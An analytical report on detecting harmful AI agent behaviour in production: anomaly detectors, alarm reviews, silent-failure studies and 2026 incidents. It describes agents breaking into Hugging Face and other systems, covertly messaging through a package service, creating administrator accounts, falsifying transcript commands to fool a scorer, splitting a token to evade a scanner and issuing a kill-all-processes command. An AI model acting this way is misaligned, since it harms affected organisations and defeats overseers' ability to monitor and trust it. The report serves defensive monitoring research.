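Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails and the session breaks no explicit rule. The first layer flags the session for its many repeated calls. The language model then analyses the full exchange, identifies systematic copying, and reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity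 and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

The first layer suits this example because the misuse consists of doing one ordinary thing too often. It could miss an agent that uses an administrator's key once, because that agent makes no more calls than usual. The language model might detect the problem from the session, but it receives only the sessions that the first layer flags. If the first layer flags 1% of a million sessions, including two of five incidents, even a perfect language model would find only those two. The operator could set the first layer to flag more sessions or send the language model a random sample of the unflagged ones, but a 1% sample would have only a 3% chance of including any of the other three incidents.

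Google lists privilege abuse among the threats its system covers, so the first layer may use other signals besides the number of calls. The overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The severity rating in the example is questionable, since copying a catalogue that any customer can browse would do little harm to most companies.

The system requires operators to record prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry's format omits by default. Agents that do not meet the requirements do not appear in the list of agents an operator can monitor. Detection runs separately from the agent's work, so it does not delay the agent but cannot stop the action that raises the alarm. According to Help Net Security, developers can program an agent to check for findings and block its later tool calls. This could interrupt an agent copying a large catalogue, but it could not prevent damage from a single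 destructive command.

### What 610 alarms contained

Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, has published a rare count of what its alarms turned out to be. It uses a detector to find dangerous activity by agents, mainly users' attempts to misuse them for cyberattacks. The company reviewed 610 flagged sessions in which its own staff used agents, checking the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the results.

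| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Reviewers had to read about 29 sessions for each confirmed case. Precision would rise only to 8% even if all the candidates and unresolved cases proved real. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence could replace information about who had authorised the work. The 21 confirmed cases include attempts that other safeguards blocked, so not all of them caused harm.

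A precision of 3.4% is higher than the base-rate arithmetic predicts for very rare incidents. However, Snowflake cautions that the review does not measure accuracy in production, since the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used conservative criteria, and 26 cases remained unresolved.

The review also provides no information about recall, because it covers only sessions that raised an alarm. The detector found all 21 incidents if the other sessions contained none, but only 10% of incidents if they contained another 189, and the table would be identical in both cases. Telling these cases apart would require reviewing sessions without alarms, and when incidents are rare, a random sample of those sessions would have to be very large.

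In a second account of the system, Snowflake describes trials that partly achieved this. The detector has two stages. In the first, a small model reads every session. This probably costs more to run than a statistical scan, but it lets the detector flag sessions based on what an agent did as well as how often. A larger model then assesses the flagged sessions using added context, such as the user's role and permissions. The system removes access keys and user identities before the models read a session. This protects employees' privacy but could hide an agent's use of someone else's key, unless the added context reveals it.

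One trial covered about 6,000 sessions by employees who test the company's security. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by every participant but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. Such context can remove many false alarms, but it could also hide real misuse by someone whose job makes attacks look normal.

The other trial covered about 12,000 agent runs by engineers, and the detector flagged three people. Two were doing software development that resembled a network scan. In the third case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. This is one of the few published examples of a live monitor finding a single harmful action by an agent. One case in 12,000 runs is about 83 per million, but because this estimate rests on one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 460 per million.

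Three other models independently classified every trace, including those the detector had classified as harmless, and people reviewed the traces on which the models' classifications differed. This is a sensible way to look for missed incidents, but Snowflake does not report the results. Human reviewers would still not have seen an incident that all the models classified as harmless.

Snowflake says it now processes about 18,000 agent runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36, which a small team could read. The company also mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast models that make such decisions, but doesn't describe the test data. Accuracy means little when incidents are rare. In the trial with one confirmed incident among 12,000 runs, a program that never raised an alarm would have been more than 99.99% accurate, counting only the confirmed incident.

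### A monitor that can pause an agent

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. After the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, OpenAI suspended access and added several safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can intervene while the agent is still working. Checks on individual actions were not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. In one case, the model split an access token in two so that a scanner would not recognise it.

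The monitor checks for signs that the model is evading a user's instructions or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm interrupts the session and takes a few minutes of the user's attention. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. OpenAI does not say how many alarms the monitor raised or how many were false.

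OpenAI tested the safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that all those they missed were of low severity. This is encouraging, but the test covered only misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. It was also not an exact replay, because the model did not always repeat its earlier actions.

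The severity ratings also deserve scrutiny. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its computing environment, but the command timed out before it could run. The rating may be fair, since the damage would have been confined to one environment. But if reviewers rate severity by what happened instead of what could have happened, they will underrate near misses, which are a valuable source of information about rare disasters.

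OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is too short to tell much about rare events, and the claim depends partly on how well the monitor detects evasion.

### The matrix profile on production metrics

Google's overview does not specify which statistics its first layer uses. Sentry, which sells software for monitoring applications, uses the matrix profile in a live product that monitors metrics such as the number of software issues or the share of requests that fail. *Robust Time Series Monitoring*, by Senthamarai and Seth, explains how the matrix profile works together with Prophet, a forecasting program from Meta.

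Sentry's system combines two methods, the matrix profile and Prophet. The matrix profile finds stretches of a metric whose shape has no close match elsewhere in the data. Prophet models the trend and the daily, weekly and yearly cycles, then predicts a range for each value. It can also account for known events, such as holidays. The system raises an alert if both methods find an anomaly, or if either finds one with high confidence.

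The two methods partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. Because of normalisation, the matrix profile does not capture the size of a burst, but Prophet would flag values far above its forecast. The matrix profile can detect an unusual shape even if every value is within the normal range. In one example from Sentry's production data, the metric's daily low had started much earlier than usual, though the alert looked false until it was inspected more closely.

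Requiring both methods to flag a reading can greatly reduce false alarms. One threshold that Senthamarai and Seth mention, the 99th percentile of distances, flags about 1% of the data whether or not anything is wrong. With 100,000 metrics measured once an hour, that would be 1,000 flags an hour. If Prophet also flagged 1% of normal readings, and the two methods' false alarms were unrelated, both would flag the same reading only 10 times an hour. In practice, the same harmless event, such as a sale, would often trigger both.

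Live use revealed that with a 50-hour window, a brief spike could cause alerts for 50 hours, because the spike stayed in the window that long. Sentry now smooths the results by a majority vote and uses Prophet to judge when a metric has recovered. This makes the alerts less annoying, but the system might not report a second incident soon after the first.

Sentry also had to limit computation. It fits its models once a day, scores new readings as they arrive, and keeps 28 days of summarised data in fast storage. Monthly routines could look new each time because of the 28-day limit.

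Senthamarai and Seth give examples of successful alerts but do not report precision or recall. They show that a company can run the matrix profile on live data at large scale, which the laboratory tests could not establish. However, the system analyses totals, not individual agent runs, so a single call with a stolen key would barely change the data it analyses.

### Clustering live conversations

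*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its AI assistant, Claude. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of clusters. A language model then gives each cluster a title and description, and the system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

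To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster that falls below a minimum number of accounts or a minimum number of conversations. The main text of the paper does not give these numbers, but any useful minimum removes a cluster of one conversation. This is deliberate, because a description of such a cluster could reveal what one person discussed.

A single severe incident may go unnoticed even without the minimum cluster size. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so the incident will often end up in a large cluster on a similar subject. If someone obtains dangerous help in one of 100 conversations about cloud servers, the cluster's title will probably describe the other 99, and the analyst would see nothing unusual.

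Anthropic removes the minimum cluster sizes when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and it lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. Removing the minimums preserves small clusters but does not separate out an incident that has been grouped into a large cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio finds only patterns that span many conversations and is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

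Clio works much better for detecting coordinated activity. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators determined that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, when nobody could list every kind of misuse in advance.

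Clusters can also reveal what other detectors miss. Tamkin and colleagues asked a language model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes and often failed to flag translations of explicit content. They also wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A review of alarms alone, like Snowflake's, could not have revealed the missed cases. However, the comparison assumes that the language model's ratings are correct, and it works only for failures common enough to affect a cluster's average.

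Agent traces would be harder for Clio than ordinary conversations. In a manual check of 200 conversations, 96% of the summaries were accurate, and the main problem was that summaries of long conversations with several topics left out some requests. Agent traces can be much longer, which would also raise the cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of about $49 for 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each. At the same prices, just reading 100,000 traces of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500.

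### Failures that raised no useful alarm

Records of failures in live systems can show what monitors miss, but only if someone eventually notices the failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses eight weeks of incidents in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks on its configuration and behaviour. Even so, the paper documents 22 failures during which all the automatic indicators showed normal operation. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

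| Kind of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A monitoring script stops because of a difference between operating systems |
| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looks for a file in the wrong place and runs for five days without it |
| The error message disappears or loses its cause | 5 | An exhausted free quota reaches the operator only as "Bad Gateway" |
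| A fabricated result hides the error | 4 | A model turns error messages into a news analysis |
| A necessary step never happens, or a diagnostic tool fails | 8 | Nobody adds a new job to the schedule |

The fabricated news analysis began when an invalid character caused a request to fail. A logging mistake then put the error messages where the language model's research notes should have been. The model wrote a confident report on a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Because every component had apparently completed its task, a detector that examined only the sequence of steps could easily have missed the failure. A detector that read the text might have flagged the error messages in the model's input.

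In another incident, the assistant saved notes in a file that the software also used as a control file. For the next 13 hours, it answered every message with a code that the software removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. A series of message lengths would have dropped to zero and stayed there, and discord methods handle such flat stretches badly. A simple alarm for several unanswered messages in a row would have worked better. The job that nobody scheduled left no log, so only a comparison with the list of expected jobs could have revealed it.

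People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output. Wu acknowledges that this may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The system also used a language model to review the previous day's output. The model found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also made mistakes and once reported that text had been cut off when it had not.

Wu also examined whether the automatic checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have prevented it. In no case could they have fully prevented the incident, though in two cases they could have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. The checks Wu added afterward covered 13 of the 15 incidents well enough to block at least half of similar failures. These results support the case for methods that do not need a list of known failures, but they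 do not show that an anomaly detector would have found these incidents.

The study includes only failures that someone eventually noticed and fully investigated, so it may omit the failures that went unnoticed longest. It covers one system with one human operator. The operator and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper, as Wu discloses.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers more systems in less detail. It collects 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and sorts them into 23 kinds of failure. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while its health checks reported no problem. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

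In one company, a scheduled job changed the model that computed embeddings for stored documents but not the one for users' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the system answered questions from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. A matrix profile of the similarity scores might have flagged the sudden fall, but normalisation would have made later windows look ordinary. An alarm with a fixed minimum similarity would have kept firing. Paul and Nandy introduced silent failures into their own test system and caught 73% of them with quality checks, including a minimum similarity of 0.62.

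The dataset includes only incidents that had a documented cause and either visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. Unnoticed or unexplained failures are therefore missing, and the true average time to detection is probably longer. The company reports came from a few organisations, and the open-source reports came mostly from users of two popular frameworks. The individual accounts may also contain errors. In one, a program supposedly failed because 0.85 had become 0.85000000000000001, but standard double-precision arithmetic stores both as the same number.

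Neither study reports how many runs had no incident, so neither provides a base rate. Neither grades incidents by severity. Six of Paul and Nandy's 150 incidents involved an agent or tool gaining permissions it should not have had. These are the closest to the stolen-key example, but the paper does not report how much harm they did.

Wu counted at least 28 cases in which an error signal existed but did not reach a person in a usable form. The problem took a new form each time, such as a missing message, a misleading one or a fabricated report. A motif search relies on similar shapes, so it could connect eight scripts that fail because of the same missing line of code. It would probably not connect a backup that fails for 60 days with an invented news story. A method that groups failures by cause would be more likely to connect those two, once someone had found and explained them.

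## Case reports of severe incidents and how they were found

Collections of silent failures rarely record how much harm each failure caused. Four incidents from 2026 were clearly serious, because in each one AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

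Google's Gemini entered three real systems during a cybersecurity test in May, and the incident was confirmed in September. In the Help Net Security interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, attributes the incident to a configuration error that gave the agent internet access. He says the agent eventually recognised the mistake and stopped.

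In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), the agent apparently did not reach any personal medical information. OpenAI learned of the incident in August.

At least three of the four incidents happened in tests of hacking skills. Developers often switch off safeguards in such tests and ask agents to attack systems, so the logs contain far more attack commands than ordinary deployment logs.

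| Incident | First action | Discovery | Disclosure | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from its own side | 11 July: agents enter production systems | By 13 July | 16 July | A language model sorted security signals, and several related ones pointed to a break-in |
| Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | 8 July: agents reach the internet | 19 July: alert; 20 July: link to Hugging Face | 21 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then a comparison of stolen credentials |
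| Three organisations, Anthropic's models | April | By 30 July | 30 July | – |
| Three systems, Gemini | May | By September | September | – |
| Medicare portal | June | August | By October | – |

"By" marks the latest possible time of discovery, since a company must discover an incident before it can disclose it. A dash means it is unclear how the incident was discovered.

### How Hugging Face found the break-in

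Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the break-in to a system that uses a language model to separate important security signals from daily noise. The company recognised the break-in from the correlation between several signals. A discord search on a single series could have found it only if one signal had been unusual enough by itself.

The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. According to Dubach's analysis on a personal blog, the company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend slowed its response, although the company does not say so.

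Hugging Face then used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A two-stage monitor could have the same problem if its second stage uses a commercial model, because the safety filters might block the most serious sessions.

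*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical timeline from Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs in an outside computing environment that the agents had used, then matched them with records from its own platform. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and the company used language models to decipher most of the encrypted ones. During the attack, a detector based on text embeddings would have extracted little information from these commands, although the encrypted text might have looked unusual.

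### The warnings OpenAI received

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But they could all reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and they used it as a message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several earlier signs of trouble, some from training runs before the test.

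| Date | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent use a message board and noticed forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and repaired it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
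| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test the same day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The first three came before the break-in. The logs had recorded the activity, automated tools had flagged some of it, and people had reviewed the results. A discord search that ranked the June activity first would have sent another alert to staff who had already decided the test could continue.

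Part of the problem was that information did not reach the right people. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance in early July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

The alert on 19 July came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not from the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two in response to its own incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI learned that it was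 responsible. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's logs showed that its agents had the credentials, and Hugging Face's logs showed that an intruder had stolen them. Searching either company's logs could have revealed suspicious activity, but identifying the intruder required comparing the two.

OpenAI says that the monitor it has since deployed, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, another of its reviewing models would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These are the company's own claims about an incident it already understood, and it does not say how many false alarms either system would raise. Earlier detection would have helped only if someone had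 acted on it, so OpenAI now requires staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Whether the logs could have revealed the incidents

Nobody has publicly run a motif or discord search on the logs of these four incidents, so any judgment about what one might have found relies on hindsight about what to look for. In making that judgment, it helps to ask whether a field in the log recorded the event, whether the event was unlike earlier activity, and whether it lasted long enough to alter a window.

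| Incident | Recorded in a field? | Unlike earlier activity? | Long enough to alter a window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's logs | Yes | Yes in May, less clearly in July | Yes, it lasted for days |
| Hugging Face, its own logs | Yes, though many commands were encrypted | Probably | Yes, about two days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Probably, as the target of each command | Perhaps only in the target | Unclear |
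| Gemini test | Probably, as the target of each command | Perhaps only in the target | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | Probably, as the name of each file | Perhaps only in the missing permission | Possibly not |

OpenAI's logs contained plenty of evidence. In July, the agents wrote messages as directory names in the package service, which left records of new directories in a system that agents were only meant to download from. Responders eventually disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An agent has no legitimate reason to create an administrator account during such a test, so a rule that flagged any such account could have caught the first one without measuring how unusual it was.

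By July, however, this kind of activity was no longer new. Agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April and posted their first message on 12 May. If an operator had used June as the reference for normal behaviour, it would already have included messages between agents. A left-discord search would have scored the earliest activity highest, and the July messages might have closely matched earlier activity. But the agents switched from files to directory names in July, so a detector that distinguished between the two could have flagged the second board as new as well.

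Counting the messages could also have hidden a rise in the more serious ones. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the main model involved. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. To detect this rise, an analyst would have needed a way to judge the severity of messages and then track the serious ones separately.

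The records were not always reliable. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine more than a thousand transcripts. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale. In those parts, the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The agents did this to fool the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had solved their tasks.

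OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the outside researchers' finding, unless the two statements refer to different records or cases. Either way, a detector is more trustworthy if it uses records from a system the agent can't alter than if it relies on the agent's own account of its commands. The agents didn't seem to try to falsify their reasoning, and often openly discussed their plans to deceive the scorer, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have found evidence that a falsified command would have hidden.

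Unusual activity is hard to recognise in the Anthropic and Gemini incidents because an agent in a cybersecurity test is supposed to break into a practice system. If it breaks into a real one instead, it may use the same tools in the same order, and only the target's address may differ. A detector that uses log templates, which leave out addresses, could not tell two such runs apart.

A list of permitted targets would be a much simpler way to catch this. Assaraf includes one among the controls missing from the Gemini test, along with network isolation, limited credentials and an independent check before each action. His company sells monitoring software, so he has an interest in the subject, but here he recommends controls that would have prevented the incident rather than detected it later. The agent's recognition of its mistake could also have been a useful signal if its reasoning mentioned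 it, but only after the agent had entered the systems.

The Medicare incident is harder to reconstruct. An agent that researches public spending would normally download many files from government websites. A request for a non-public file may look just like a request for a public one, and if the server returns the file, there may be no error in either the agent's log or the server's. The requests differ in whether the agent has permission, and Wang and colleagues found that logging systems often do not record this. The portal's operator would know which files were public, but the company running the agent might not.

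### A surge of messages and a single file

The message board is the strongest candidate for time-series detection. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used it, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or roughly 550 an hour. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message, and activity peaked on 11 July, when hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

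Whether a matrix profile would have shown this surge depends on which events the analyst counted. Suppose the package service normally handled 200 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 15, and the analyst used 60-minute windows. The messages would add about 9 requests a minute. If they arrived steadily throughout a window, normalisation would subtract the increase and leave the shape unchanged. If they began halfway through, the new shape would be at a distance of about 2.3 from the old one. Two unrelated windows of this length are about 11 apart, so the start of the surge would not stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

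A series that counted only new directories would be flat until 8 July, assuming agents normally created almost none, and then rise to hundreds an hour. The window containing the rise would have no close match in the past unless an earlier surge resembled it. But a simple alarm for more than ten new directories an hour would also have caught the surge, probably with less delay. The case is therefore stronger evidence for counting the right events than for any special advantage of discords.

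The number of different agents that write to the same place would be another useful series. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, so even two agents writing to one directory would have been a warning. A detector that read one trace at a time would have missed this pattern unless the agent's text mentioned the others. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Comparing runs on these tasks with runs on the others, as Hodoscope compares groups, might have revealed that agents with apparently impossible tasks behaved differently.

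Hugging Face's reconstruction also shows a clear peak. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals of 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July (44% of the total), 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. However, investigators assembled this series after the attack from logs in different places, and the first two days came before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. The company's own logs would have mixed the later actions with its ordinary traffic, so the peak might have been much less obvious there.

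A single file access would barely change a count series. In the example with 200 requests a minute, one extra request would move a window by about 0.07, compared with about 2.3 for the start of the message surge. Shorter windows would not help, because one extra request is still far smaller than the usual minute-to-minute variation. If the Medicare incident consisted of a few successful downloads, a search for unusual traffic volumes would probably have missed it.

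The sequence of tool calls would probably not help either, because research agents routinely search for files, open them and summarise them. A detector that used file names might flag this one as unusual, but these agents constantly open files they have not opened before.

### What collections of incidents leave out

Four incidents are too few to show how severe incidents are usually found. METR's larger catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), contains 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's reports on its models supply 21 of the 24 public cases, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how often its models misbehave.

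In 25 of the cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the catalogue.

That conclusion is encouraging but partly circular, because an incident can enter the catalogue only if someone notices it and describes it in enough detail. If an agent had erased all evidence of its actions, nobody could have added the case. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. METR also left out many milder ones. It found more than 100 cases of cheating in its evaluations and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

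The catalogue grades severity, unlike most labelled datasets used to test detectors. Each case gets one level for how far the agent exceeded its task and another for how far it deceived people. Both levels are based on how much oversight would have been needed to stop or catch the behaviour. Within each level, a language model rates how hard the same act would have been for a human. These ratings do not measure harm directly. Deleting the only copy of a database takes one easy command, so it could get a lower rating than an elaborate trick that did no damage.

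In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) studies failures that monitoring does not reveal. She calls a failure silent if people discover it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. Of the 36 incidents she could verify from public sources, 19 (53%) were silent. This is close to the 51% in Paul and Nandy's collection, but the similarity is weak evidence of a general rate because neither collection is a random sample of failures.

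Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share of silent failures could plausibly be from about 37% to 68%. Some of the cases are also silent by definition, because two of Bajaj's six failure classes, failures of evaluation and failures of operation, include only silent cases. Her full dataset has 50 incidents, but the other 14 are synthetic composites and cannot show how often real failures go unnoticed.

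Her distinction between structural and incidental blindness is more useful here than the percentage. Blindness is structural if no available signal could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable signal exists but nobody monitors it. The message board was incidental blindness at most, since the records existed and staff had seen some of them. An operator whose logs and other data contained nothing about permissions would be structurally blind to an access to a non-public file. A better algorithm can help with incidental blindness, but fixing structural blindness requires new data.

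Bajaj also describes a system, studied by Pandey, whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5. A discord search on the accuracy series would have found nothing, but a series that measured variety would have shown the fall.

### Time to detection and time to disclosure

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger contained 59 public incidents on 30 October, dated from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

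The ledger's median combines the time a company needed to notice the incident with the time it took to investigate, make repairs and decide what to publish, so it can't be used to judge how well monitoring works. A company that noticed a break-in within an hour and announced it ten weeks later would have the same delay as one that took ten weeks to notice and announced it at once.

The two times were far apart in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face discovered the break-in within about two days of the agents entering its production systems and disclosed it after five days. OpenAI began its response after an alert 11 days after the agents regained internet access. It connected them to the Hugging Face break-in a day later and disclosed its role the day after that. Counting from 26 May, when staff first saw the message board in use, OpenAI took 55 days to connect its agents with the break-in.

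OpenAI learned of the access to the Medicare portal one to three months after it happened, depending on the exact dates in June and August. The breaches by Anthropic's models became public three to four months after the earliest evaluations involved, and confirmation of the Gemini incident took three to five months. These last two intervals are only upper bounds on the time to discovery.

The median of 70 days is probably too low for all incidents. The ledger was compiled at the end of October, so it could include an incident from early September only if disclosure took less than about two months. It therefore omits recent incidents that were slower to be disclosed, as well as incidents that companies never discover or disclose.

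Detection times were much shorter in a survey of 600 heads of security by the security company Trellix. Help Net Security reports that they said it took them about seven hours to detect an insider incident, and that most included the actions of AI agents in that category. But the figure also covers human employees, who caused most of the incidents. Respondents also had to base their estimates on incidents they knew about, and 63% said they could not see well enough how employees used AI tools, which suggests that the estimates left out some incidents.

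Disclosures also rarely contain enough detail for others to test a detector. Manifold found that only 24% of the 59 incidents in its ledger (about 14) had a fully disclosed root cause, and only 12% (about 7) came with the exact model and version. A fair test would need the full logs, including the ordinary runs from the same period, so that researchers could count false alarms.
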